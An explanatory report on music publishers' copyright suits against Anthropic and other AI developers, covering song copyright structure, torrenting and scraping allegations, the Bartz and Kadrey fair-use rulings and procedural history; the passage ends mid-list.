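# Music publishers' copyright claims over AI training, compared with book authors' suits

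## Songs as copyrighted works, and who is suing over them

Music publishers are suing AI developers for copying songs to train their models. These suits concern lyrics and written music; separate cases cover recordings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text by processing billions or trillions of words, and the publishers allege that those words included lyrics they own. Most of their US suits name Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic rejects the allegations, and its main defence is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Book authors have brought similar claims against Anthropic and Meta, and judges ruled on fair use in two of those cases in June 2025. How far those rulings apply to songs depends partly on how copyright law divides a song into parts.

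### One track, two copyrights

A track on a streaming service contains two works that the law protects separately. These are the musical composition, which is the song's music and any lyrics, and the sound recording, which is a particular performance of that song. Songwriters usually place their compositions with a music publisher, which owns or administers the rights and licenses them on the writers' behalf. A record label usually controls the recording.

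Two groups of music publishers are suing over the composition "Eye of the Tiger", but neither is suing over the recording by the band Survivor. Concord, Universal and ABKCO list the song in Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), their second suit against Anthropic. The other group claims it in Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). Both claims can be valid, because publishers often hold only a share of a song, and each group pleads that it controls its catalogue "in whole or in part".

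Each kind of owner licenses different uses. A website needs only the publishers' permission to print the words to "Eye of the Tiger", as does a firm selling a piano arrangement. A band that records its own version needs a licence for the composition but not for Survivor's recording. A film director who wants Survivor's own performance on the soundtrack needs licences for both the composition and the recording.

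An AI developer can face several plaintiffs over one song, as Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) points out. The corporate names add to the confusion because Universal, Sony and Warner each have a publishing business and a record business, and the two can be in different lawsuits against different defendants at the same time.

### What publishers license, and how songs reach a text model

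A publisher earns money from a composition by licensing each use of it. Concord, Universal and ABKCO mention licences for recordings, public performances, films, television, advertisements, printed and digital songbooks, lyric websites and the aggregators that supply lyrics to other services. The publisher collects the fees and pays the songwriters their share. BMG holds rights in nearly four million compositions, according to its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). Publishers have recently begun to license compositions for AI training as well. Universal's publishing arm has agreed terms with Udio, which makes an AI music generator, and with KLAY, a music technology company.

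A composition can enter a text model's training data in several forms. The most obvious is a lyric page on a licensed site such as Musixmatch or LyricFind, which normally shows the title and the writers' names because the publishers' licences typically require those credits. Sheet music prints the words beneath the notes, and songbooks from firms such as Hal Leonard and Alfred Music collect many songs in one volume. Lyrics also appear in general-purpose collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. The publishers allege that Anthropic drew on all of these and also torrented pirated songbooks.

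Plain text preserves a songbook's words far better than its notes, which helps explain why the suits against Anthropic are mostly about lyrics, although the copyright covers words and music together. In its motion to dismiss part of the publishers' second suit, Anthropic argued that the relevant work is the full composition and that the publishers never alleged that Anthropic had one (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*). It made this argument only about the removal of song credits. On the copying claims, the publishers argue that taking the lyrics is taking a protected part of the composition.

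Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also say that Anthropic regards lyrics on the open web as "freely" available, and that this view is wrong. They reply that lyric sites pay for the right to display the words and typically return part of their advertising revenue to the publishers. On that account, the lyrics are free to read, but the sites' licence covers display on the site and gives third parties no right to copy the site in bulk. Whether a developer needs such a right is a separate question that depends on fair use.

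### The exclusive rights, and two ways to infringe them

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act reserves certain acts to the copyright owner. The publishers rely on four of these exclusive rights:

- **Reproduction** is the right to make copies. It reaches a downloaded songbook, a copy of a lyric in a training dataset, and a lyric that a chatbot writes out in an answer.
- **Distribution** is the right to pass copies to the public. It matters most for torrenting, because BitTorrent software usually uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads.
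- **Public display** is the right to show the work publicly, which is what a lyric site pays for.
- **Derivative works** are adaptations, such as a translation or a rewritten verse. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell extend the idea to lyrics "in the style of" their songwriters. That is the more ambitious end of the claim, since copyright protects a writer's expression and leaves style free for others to use.

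Each right is separate, so a single torrented file can lead to one claim for copying and another for distribution. The publishers do not invoke the right of public performance, which would matter if someone sang or played the songs.

These suits also include two claims under different provisions that do not allege copying as such. One concerns copyright management information (CMI), which includes titles, writers' names, ownership notices and similar details attached to a work. Federal law forbids removing CMI in circumstances that would help or hide infringement. The other concerns circumvention, or getting around a technical lock on protected material.

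Infringement can be direct or secondary. A direct infringer carries out one of the reserved acts without permission, while a secondary infringer is liable for someone else's infringement. BMG pleads both of the usual forms of secondary liability against Anthropic, contributory and vicarious. Contributory infringement, as BMG pleads it, means knowing about the infringement and materially contributing to it, or inducing it. BMG alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics knowing that users would get lyrics back, and then marketed and hosted the service. Vicarious infringement doesn't require such knowledge. It requires the right and ability to control the infringing activity and a direct financial benefit from it. BMG argues that Anthropic can retrain the model or cut off users, and that it charges business customers by the word, so it earns revenue from both a request for lyrics and the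 reply.

The distinction matters because when a user asks Claude for a song's lyrics and Claude supplies them, the law could treat either Anthropic or the user as having made the copy. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises an April 2026 filing in which Anthropic contends that users cause any lyric outputs. If a court agreed, the direct claim over outputs would fail and the publishers would have to rely on secondary liability for them. Their claims over copying for training would remain, since users take no part in that copying.

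### Fair use, and the two rulings on books

A defendant that has copied a protected work can still escape liability by showing that the use was fair. Section 107 of the Copyright Act directs courts to consider four factors:

1. **Purpose and character of the use:** a court looks at whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original.
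2. **Nature of the copyrighted work:** creative works, song lyrics among them, get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. **Amount and substantiality of the portion used:** a court compares what the defendant took, in quantity and importance, with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
4. **Effect on the market:** a court considers whether the use harms the value of the work or the market for it, including markets the owner could reasonably expect to license.

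Judges weigh the factors together, and no single one settles the outcome in every case.

Most of the argument over how the fair use factors apply to language models comes from two cases about books. Authors filed one of them, the class action *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on their books was fair use, but he refused to extend the defence to pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. The parties settled for $1.5 billion that September.

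In *Kadrey v. Meta*, filed in the same court, a group of authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, also in June 2025, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He indicated that better evidence could defeat the defence in another case.

In the song cases, Anthropic now cites the *Bartz* holding on training as precedent, while the publishers cite the same litigation for its findings about piracy. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) quotes the passage in which Alsup called the use of works for training "quintessentially transformative".

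### The publishers' suits against Anthropic

Publishers had brought five suits against Anthropic by the end of August 2026. The table draws on three of the complaints and two Music Business Worldwide articles, *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* and a later survey of the litigation, *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*. Two of the suits also name Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Benjamin Mann.

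| Suit | Filed | Plaintiffs | Works listed | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord I* | 18 October 2023 | Concord, Universal and ABKCO publishers | 499 | Infringement through training and outputs; removal of CMI |
| *Concord II* | 28 January 2026 | The same publishing groups | 20,517 for training and outputs; 714 for torrenting | Against Anthropic, Amodei and Mann: direct infringement by torrenting. Against Anthropic alone: direct, contributory and vicarious infringement; removal of CMI |
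| BMG | 17 March 2026 | BMG Rights Management | 493 | Direct infringement (two counts); contributory infringement; vicarious infringement; removal of CMI |
| Round Hill | 17 August 2026 | Round Hill Music LP and five affiliates | 500 | Direct infringement; circumvention; removal of CMI |
| Sony and Warner Chappell | 28 August 2026 | 35 companies in the Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell groups | "Tens of thousands" for training and outputs; "hundreds or more" for torrenting | Against Anthropic, Amodei and Mann: direct infringement by torrenting. Against Amodei and Mann: contributory infringement by torrenting. Against Anthropic alone: direct infringement; removal of CMI |

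The numbers are a poor guide to how many songs each plaintiff believes Anthropic copied, partly because several of the lists are samples. Round Hill calls its 500 songs a representative "bellwether" and says it may add ten thousand or more. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell describe their lists as illustrative. The *Concord II* figures in the table come from the original complaint, which the publishers have since amended to cover roughly 21,000 works.

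*Concord II* resulted from *Bartz*. Concord Music Group and the other plaintiffs allege that Anthropic concealed its torrenting from them during *Concord I*, and that they learned of it only in July 2025, after Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* made it public. They tried to add claims about the torrenting to their existing case, but Anthropic successfully opposed the change, arguing that it would "fundamentally transform" the dispute. The publishers then filed a new suit, which also challenges Claude models that Anthropic had released in the meantime.

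The suits make different claims. *Concord II* and BMG allege that Anthropic is secondarily liable for what its users do with Claude. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell bring a secondary claim only against Amodei and Mann personally, for allegedly directing employees to torrent books. Round Hill pleads no secondary infringement against Anthropic, but it is the only one of the five to allege circumvention.

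An Anthropic spokesperson told Hong that the most recent suit, brought by Sony and Warner Chappell, was "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and repeated claims already pending in the earlier cases. One law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, does represent the plaintiffs in that suit and in both *Concord* cases. But the catalogues differ, and a publisher can recover only for songs in which it holds rights, so an award to Universal would not compensate Warner Chappell.

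*Concord I* has gone furthest. Judge Eumi Lee refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025, finding that money could compensate for any harm, and in October 2025 she let key parts of the case proceed. Both sides then sought summary judgment, a ruling without trial on facts that are not seriously disputed. In their motion of 23 March 2026, covered in PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers ask Lee to find infringement of all 499 songs, in training and in outputs, and to reject fair use for both. She heard argument in October 2026. At one hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

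Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November 2026 the judge in *Concord II* dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei and gave the publishers leave to amend. The size of the setback for the publishers is uncertain, but the headline suggests a broader dismissal than the defendants requested. Anthropic had moved to dismiss the claims about outputs and CMI, and Amodei the claim that he had personally infringed by torrenting. Neither motion sought to dismiss the torrenting and training claims against the company.

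### Suits against other developers

Publishers have sued at least one other developer in the United States. On the day it sued Anthropic, Round Hill also sued Suno, whose product generates finished songs as audio. The suit also names Bright Data, which sells tools for collecting data from websites. Round Hill alleges that these tools let Suno take music and lyrics from licensed platforms, and accuses Bright Data of contributory infringement. The exhibit again lists 500 compositions. By its own count, Round Hill also owns 16,873 recordings, and Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* notes that the company plans to add recordings to both cases.

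BMG licensed its repertoire to Suno on 12 August 2026, in an agreement that also settled past use, but continued to sue Anthropic. In Europe, the claims over compositions have come from collecting societies, which license songs on behalf of many writers and publishers. GEMA has sued OpenAI and Suno in Germany, and Koda has sued Suno in Denmark.

The best-known music cases against AI companies are the record labels' suits against Suno and Udio, which concern recordings rather than compositions. The labels of Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies in June 2024 for copying sound recordings to train models that produce audio. US law gives a recording narrower protection than a composition. Section 114 of the Copyright Act protects only the actual recorded sounds, so a new recording that imitates an old one does not infringe, however close the likeness. A label therefore has most to gain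 from proving that the developer copied its files, whereas a publisher can also object when a model's output repeats the words or the tune. The labels' recent filings fit that pattern. On 18 September 2026 Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno over 60,202 recordings, up from 560 in the first. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels identified the additional works after gaining access to Suno's training data. They allege that Suno obtained many of them by ripping audio from YouTube and bypassing its technical protection. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony has also filed a second suit in New York against an AI music generator, over thousands of recordings. Some of the original disputes have ended in licences, after Universal and Warner settled with Udio and Warner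 settled with Suno. A label's licence for its recordings does not cover the compositions, so a developer that has settled with a label may still have to deal with the publishers.

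## Torrenting, scraping and other unlicensed sources of songs

A developer usually has to copy a text to obtain it for training, and that copy can infringe copyright even if the training is fair use. The publishers allege that Anthropic got their songs from pirated books, from web pages and from print books that it bought and scanned. The piracy allegations carry the most risk for Anthropic, because Judge Alsup refused in *Bartz* to excuse the same downloads.

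### How BitTorrent copies a file

BitTorrent lets people share large files without a central server. A user collects a file in pieces from many other users, roughly as follows:

1. The user opens a small torrent file or link, which identifies the pieces that make up the full file and gives a digital fingerprint for each.
2. The user's software finds other computers that are sharing the same file. BitTorrent users call this group a swarm.
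3. The software requests different pieces from different members of the swarm at once.
4. It checks each piece against its fingerprint and saves it to disk.
5. It offers the saved pieces to the rest of the swarm, usually while it is still downloading the others.
6. When it has every piece, it assembles the file. It can go on uploading for as long as the user leaves it running, a practice that users call seeding.

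Saving the pieces of a torrented file falls under the reproduction right, and sending them to other people falls under the distribution right. A person can copy a file without distributing it, for example by downloading a PDF from an ordinary website. Many BitTorrent programs also let users restrict uploading.

An AI developer can argue that it downloaded a book in order to train a model. It can't easily make that argument about uploading, because sending a songbook to strangers doesn't help train a model, so it would have to defend the upload as a side effect of the download. However, uploading is harder to prove. A pirated file on a company's server is good evidence of a download, but an upload may leave no such trace.

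The publishers' evidence of uploading is so far indirect. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) cites earlier court decisions that describe how BitTorrent users trade pieces of files. The *Concord II* complaint adds that other users probably shared each work thousands of times. Both points are inferences from how BitTorrent normally works, and neither establishes which settings Anthropic used or whether the pieces it uploaded included pages from a particular songbook. *Bartz* doesn't settle either question, because Alsup's findings concern downloading and the class he certified consisted of owners of the reproduction right.

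Film owners suing Meta have tried to supply more specific evidence. They say "non-human patterns" in the torrenting of their films indicate that Meta's scripts were running it to collect training material. *Order Denying Meta's motion to dismiss* (Lee, 2026) let the suit continue. A ruling at that stage takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it does not establish what Meta did.

### The sources, and what courts have found about them

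Most of the findings about Anthropic's pirated books come from Alsup's order of 17 July 2025, which certified the *Bartz* authors as a class. Concord Music Group and the other publishers quote it at length in their motion. The table compares those findings, and Alsup's earlier ruling on scanned books, with the publishers' allegations.

| Source | What it is | Court findings | What the publishers allege |
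|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | A collection of pirated books | An Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 books in early 2021 | It includes many books containing their songs |
| LibGen | A shadow library | Anthropic torrented five million files in June 2021 | The files included songbooks and sheet music, and Anthropic uploaded them too |
| PiLiMi | A shadow library copied from Z-Library | Anthropic torrented at least two million files in July 2022 | The same as for LibGen |
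| The Pile | A training dataset assembled from many smaller ones | No ruling on whether Anthropic infringed by using it | It contains their lyrics, and Anthropic still trains on it |
| Common Crawl | A large collection of web pages | No ruling on whether Anthropic infringed by using it | It contains lyrics from licensed sites |
| Licensed lyric sites | Musixmatch, LyricFind, Genius and others | No ruling on whether Anthropic infringed by copying them | Anthropic took lyrics from them without permission |
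| Scanned books | Print books, often second-hand, that Anthropic bought and digitised | Scanning them was fair use | They include hundreds of songbooks or more, and Anthropic had no permission to scan them |

The two shadow libraries overlapped heavily. Z-Library began as a copy of LibGen, and PiLiMi was a copy of Z-Library. According to the *Concord II* complaint, Anthropic's engineers compared the five million LibGen books they already had with the seven million on PiLiMi, and took only the two million they lacked. The files were complete books in formats such as PDF and EPUB. Anthropic also downloaded a catalogue for each library, listing details such as title, author and ISBN.

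Those catalogues matter to the publishers because Alsup's findings are about books in general, and he did not decide which songs the books contained. In August 2025 the publishers still relied on outside sources, including a LibGen search tool from *The Atlantic*, to work out what Anthropic had probably downloaded. A magistrate judge gave them access to better evidence the next month, as the headline of PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) indicates. The order covered both the LibGen and PiLiMi datasets.

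The books that the publishers cite include *The Best Songs Ever*, which contains "Candle in the Wind" and "Every Breath You Take", and *Elton John—Greatest Hits Songbook*, which contains "Rocket Man". The publishers must still show that the file Anthropic downloaded contained each song and that they own the rights they claim in it. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell make similar allegations about their own catalogues, naming "Livin' On a Prayer", "September" and "Hallelujah" among the works they say were torrented.

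Anthropic denies training any commercial Claude model on the LibGen or PiLiMi books. If that is right, it helps the company against a claim that Claude learned lyrics from those books. But it also makes the downloads harder to defend as a step in training Claude.

The *Concord II* complaint cites a research paper Anthropic published in 2021, which is good evidence that the company used The Pile and Common Crawl at that time. The Pile includes Books3 and subtitles from 173,651 YouTube videos, some of which the publishers allege were official music videos or lyric videos. They also allege, without citing a source, that Anthropic still uses The Pile for its newest models. Anthropic's account of the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, lists only broad categories such as public internet content and non-public data from third parties.

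Lyrics from a licensed website raise a different legal issue from a pirated songbook, because the site was a lawful source. Fortune (2026) reports that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell accuse Anthropic of scraping licensed lyrics as well as torrenting. Alsup's ruling on pirated books gives them limited help with the scraping claim. For that claim, they need to show that copying lyrics for training is not fair use, or that the scraping was unlawful for some other reason.

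Under current rulings, the allegation about scanned books is the weakest of the acquisition claims. Alsup held that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought, because it destroyed each paper copy and replaced it with a digital one that it didn't share outside the company. The publishers reply that Google scanned books to build a free search tool that helps readers find them, while Anthropic scanned them for its own purposes. But Alsup relied on the scan being a change of format by someone who had paid for the book, not on any benefit to the public, and that reasoning seems to apply to songbooks as well as novels. His ruling would not excuse a later output that repeats a song from a scanned book.

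### The pirated library in *Bartz*

Anthropic asked Alsup to treat everything it did with the authors' books as training, but he considered the purpose of each set of copies separately. He found that Anthropic had downloaded the pirated books to build a permanent library from which it could choose texts for training or anything else. His fair use ruling on training therefore did not cover the pirated copies.

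Several facts supported that distinction. Anthropic never trained on many of the books, and it planned to keep its copies "forever". It kept them even after it became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to Alsup's opinion, which the publishers quote. Amodei acknowledged that there were many places to buy books, but wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

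Alsup went further and doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. He did not need to decide that case, because Anthropic had kept its copies. The narrower ground of his ruling therefore would not cover a developer that pirated books and promptly deleted them.

Even the narrower ground may be limited. Copyright gives an owner control over making copies, but no separate right against keeping them. The infringing act is the download, so keeping a book matters mainly as evidence of why Anthropic downloaded it. That evidence is strong for a book Anthropic never intended to use in training, but weaker for one it downloaded as a candidate for training and later used. Developers have to collect and examine texts before choosing among them, and Anthropic could argue that this is an ordinary part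 of training.

It is also unclear how much a pirated source should count against fair use. The four statutory factors do not mention where a defendant got its copy, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court expressed doubt that bad faith matters to fair use at all. Alsup's reasoning partly avoids this objection because it rests in part on lost sales. A company that wants a book for its library would normally buy one, and each pirated copy replaces that purchase.

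The same reasoning applies to songbooks, which shops sell in print and digital form. Each music publisher's loss looks smaller, though, because a songbook may contain a hundred songs from many publishers, and each publisher receives only part of what the buyer pays. That affects how serious the market harm is for a given song, but the downloader still hasn't paid for the songbook.

Anthropic settled with the authors before any trial or appeal could test the ruling. Piracy Monitor's *Music publishers sue Anthropic* reports that publishers now quote Alsup's description of the company's conduct as "straightforward piracy but at massive scale". Lee can find Alsup's reasoning persuasive, but one district judge's ruling does not bind another.

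### *Kadrey* on torrenting

Judge Chhabria took a different approach in *Kadrey*. The authors argued that Meta's use of shadow libraries should defeat its fair use defence, or at least that he should judge the downloads separately from the training. He agreed that downloading and training were distinct acts, but held that he had to consider the downloads in light of their ultimate purpose. He reasoned that because training Llama was highly transformative, downloading the books for that purpose was transformative too.

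The apparent conflict between the two rulings partly reflects different facts. Alsup had evidence that Anthropic kept pirated books for general use, including some it no longer planned to train on, while Chhabria considered downloads that Meta had made for training. If Lee follows both judges, the torrenting claim could depend on why Anthropic downloaded the songbooks. The judges disagree more clearly about a developer that pirates a book solely to train on it. Chhabria's reasoning would allow a fair use defence, but Alsup doubted that one could succeed.

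Chhabria said that Meta's downloads could weigh against fair use if they had helped the shadow libraries survive or spread more unlawful copies, but the authors had offered no evidence that this had happened. The publishers seem to have taken note. In the *Concord II* complaint, they allege that Anthropic's torrenting contributed to the "continued viability" of pirate libraries, which exist only while people use them. The publishers will need evidence for this, such as records of how much Anthropic uploaded.

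The *Kadrey* authors also claimed that Meta had distributed their books by uploading pieces of them during the torrenting. Neither side had asked Chhabria to decide that claim in his June 2025 ruling, so it continued after Meta won on training. A developer can thus win on fair use for training and still face liability for what its BitTorrent software sent to others.

The torrenting allegations came late in *Kadrey*. PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) reports that in January 2025 Chhabria allowed the authors to add claims tied to torrenting and ordered Meta to testify about seeding. He found no undue delay, noting that an earlier reference in the case had indicated Meta was not torrenting. Lee later denied the music publishers similar permission.

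### Why the torrenting claim is in a second suit

The publishers had been suing Anthropic for 21 months when Alsup issued his class order in July 2025. His June ruling had already described the pirated library, but the July order drew attention to the use of BitTorrent to obtain it, which gave the publishers grounds to allege uploading as well as downloading. They asked Lee for permission to amend *Concord I* on 11 August, 25 days after the order.

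Concord Music Group and the other publishers wanted to add the torrented downloads to their existing copying claim, bring a new claim for distribution, and extend their list of songs to include works in the torrented books. The deadline for amendments had passed in December 2024, so they had to show good cause. Under federal procedure, good cause depends mainly on whether the party asking for the change has been diligent.

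The publishers argued that any delay was Anthropic's fault. In March 2024 they had asked the company to identify every dataset "used to train Claude", and its answers did not mention BitTorrent or the pirate libraries. They had also asked for documents about training on copyrighted material. Their complaint about these answers is understandable, but both requests concerned training, so Anthropic could say that they did not cover the LibGen or PiLiMi books if it had never trained Claude on them.

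Lee refused the amendment on 8 October 2025. Her written order only refers to the reasons she gave at the hearing, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). ChatAI's *Music Publishers Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Illegal Downloading of 20,000 Copyrighted Songs* (2026), an AI-assisted article based on TechCrunch's reporting, attributes the refusal to the publishers' failure to investigate early enough. That fits the diligence test, but it is a second-hand account of her reasons. She did give both sides three more weeks to gather evidence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025). The publishers had wanted two months.

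The refusal left open whether the publishers could sue over the torrenting at all. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (2025) raised the possibility that they could not. Claim preclusion bars a party from bringing a claim it should have raised in an earlier suit that ended in a final judgment, and *Concord I* has not reached one. Anthropic would also have trouble arguing that the torrenting belonged in the first case, having opposed the amendment on the ground that it would transform that case.

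The publishers filed *Concord II* on 28 January 2026. Lee then declined Anthropic's request to put the new case on hold indefinitely. In her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called it the "BitTorrent Case" and wrote that it raised legal theories absent from the original one. She said that evidence-gathering on those theories should go ahead whatever happened in *Concord I*. Her order is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two cases present the same claim, though it isn't a ruling on claim preclusion.

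Lee paused the proceedings for about 90 days so that the parties could coordinate the three publisher suits then before her. She also asked them to consider first litigating a representative sample of the more than 20,000 songs at issue in *Concord II*.

The publishers have since changed the complaint twice. The first change came after the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability in a ruling for the internet provider Cox Communications. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) reports that the publishers redirected the contributory claim from Anthropic to Amodei and Mann, using newly unsealed evidence from *Bartz*. They later dropped the vicarious claim, according to AI Musicpreneur, a music industry site. Together, the changes removed the secondary claims against Anthropic but left the torrenting claims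 in place.

### Whether the publishers sued in time

US law gives a copyright owner three years to sue after a claim accrues. The publishers filed *Concord II* more than four years after the LibGen downloads and about three and a half years after those from PiLiMi. If the torrenting claim accrued when Anthropic downloaded the books, it is too late.

Most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, start the limitations period when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The publishers say they learned of the torrenting in July 2025, which would mean they sued within about six months. The Supreme Court has not endorsed this rule, but in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) it assumed the rule was valid and held that an owner who sues in time can recover damages even for older infringements.

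Anthropic has already used the three-year limit against authors who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement, as Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports. In its August 2026 motion, Anthropic did not ask Lee to dismiss the publishers' torrenting claim on any ground, though a defendant can raise a time limit later.

The defence looks difficult under the discovery rule. Anthropic would have to show that the publishers should have known about the torrenting before 28 January 2023, three years before they filed *Concord II*. The publishers did not file their first suit until almost nine months after that date. The reported criticism that they investigated too slowly during *Concord I* would not help Anthropic, because it concerns a later period. For Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, who sued in August 2026, the corresponding date is 28 August 2023. Anthropic's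 position would improve greatly if the Supreme Court rejected the discovery rule and counted the three years from the date of infringement.

### The claims against Amodei and Mann

The publishers allege in the *Concord II* complaint that Mann personally used BitTorrent to download about five million books from LibGen in June 2021, after discussing the plan with Amodei and other senior staff. They also allege that he had downloaded part of LibGen while at OpenAI, where he and Amodei worked before they helped to found Anthropic. Alsup found in his class order that an Anthropic co-founder had used BitTorrent to copy the LibGen books, which supports the central part of the publishers' account.

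In their case against Amodei, the publishers allege that he approved the downloads from both libraries and directed Mann to carry out the torrenting. They say that Amodei had called LibGen "sketchy", citing Mann's testimony in *Bartz*, and that Anthropic's archive team had described it as a "blatant violation of copyright". In *Concord I*, the magistrate judge allowed the publishers to question Amodei under oath, a decision that the law firm McKool Smith called a major win for them.

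Amodei asked Lee in August 2026 to dismiss the claim that he had directly infringed by torrenting. His lawyers argued that the complaint contains "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", Music Business Worldwide reports. They argued that everything the publishers say about him belongs under contributory infringement, a separate claim that he did not ask Lee to dismiss.

The publishers answered that a chief executive is directly liable if he authorises or directs the copying, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). General tort law gives them some support, because a company officer who orders an unlawful act is usually liable for it along with the company, even if an employee carries it out. Amodei's argument relies on a distinction specific to copyright between a direct infringer, who makes the copy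 or is its immediate cause, and a secondary infringer, who encourages someone else to copy.

The publishers don't have to show that Amodei knew the copying was unlawful to prove direct infringement, but a contributory claim depends on his state of mind, and more so since the *Cox* decision. Their evidence of what he knew seems fairly strong if the quotations are accurate and in context, because the quotations suggest he knew LibGen was a doubtful source. The contributory claim may therefore be a greater danger to him than the direct one he challenged.

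### The ruling of 4 November 2026

Anthropic filed its own motion, against the claims about outputs and CMI, on the same day as Amodei. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that the publishers called the motions "thin challenges" that misstated the law and ignored their detailed allegations. The dismissal with leave to amend came on 4 November, the date set for the hearing. Law360 says the dismissed claims alleged that the defendants "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs".

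That wording much more likely refers only to the challenged claims than to the whole case against them, since judges rarely dismiss claims that nobody has challenged. If Lee granted both motions in full, she removed only the output claim, the CMI claim and the direct claim against Amodei. The publishers would still have their claims against Anthropic for torrenting and for copying songs to train Claude. Amodei would still face the contributory claim, and Mann would still face both torrenting claims against him.

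Anthropic wanted the output claim dismissed for good, arguing that the publishers had already had several chances to identify an infringing answer from Claude, but the court allowed them to amend their complaint. It is unclear whether they have done so. To revive the output claim, they would probably need examples of Claude reproducing the songs listed in this suit, and to revive the direct claim against Amodei, they would need facts that tie him more closely to the copying itself.

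## Whether training on lyrics is fair use

A developer that has obtained a song's lyrics copies them again when it trains a model. In *Concord I*, the music publishers say these training copies infringe whatever their source, and both sides have asked Judge Lee to decide whether fair use excuses them. She called the question "unsettled" when she refused the publishers a preliminary injunction in March 2025 (Brittain, 2025). That June, two other judges of the same court held that training on particular books was fair use. Anthropic wants Lee to follow them. The publishers answer that those judges had different evidence and misapplied a Supreme Court decision.

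### How Alsup and Chhabria reasoned about training

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic copied each book into a training set, removed low-value text such as page numbers, and converted the rest into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model handles as numbers. The model then learned the statistical relationships between these tokens by processing them repeatedly. Alsup also assumed, in the authors' favour, that the finished model kept compressed copies of their books.

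He still found the training transformative because Anthropic's purpose was to build a model that could write something new, not to give people another way to read the authors' books. He compared this to a person who reads widely and then becomes a writer, and reasoned that people don't pay again each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own work.

Alsup's decision was easier because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books, and because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users to prevent that. He wrote that the authors would have had a different case if the outputs had infringed. He therefore left open whether training is still fair use when a model gives users copies of the works it was trained on.

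Judge Chhabria reached the same conclusion in *Kadrey*, reasoning that people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education but use Llama for tasks such as editing an email, translating a passage or writing a sketch. He rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Llama merely repackaged their books, because even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words of any book.

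His ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued. He also said that in many circumstances training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful, mainly because of its effect on the market. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that the two judges disagreed about that effect and about the relevance of pirated sources. But they agreed that training a general-purpose language model on books was highly transformative.

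That agreement is harder to maintain for songs because people use them differently. People look up lyrics all the time, and a lyric is usually only a few hundred words long. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite a novel, which would be too long for a normal answer anyway. A developer could therefore have a reason to want a model to memorize lyrics word for word, but not novels.

### The publishers' argument from *Warhol*

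The publishers rely most heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and in 1984 *Vanity Fair* licensed the photograph so that Andy Warhol could base an illustration on it. Warhol then made a series of images from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them for a magazine cover without paying Goldsmith. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court held that this was not enough, because the photograph and the licensed image served much the same purpose of illustrating a magazine story about Prince.

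In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers build an argument on that decision, which they develop in their later reply. It has four premises:

1. Fair use depends on the specific use of the works in the suit, so Lee should ask what Anthropic did with lyrics and not whether AI training is transformative in general.
2. Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply, alter and imitate lyrics, which is what publishers already license songs for.
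3. Anthropic says it had no particular need for these lyrics, so it has no other justification for copying them.
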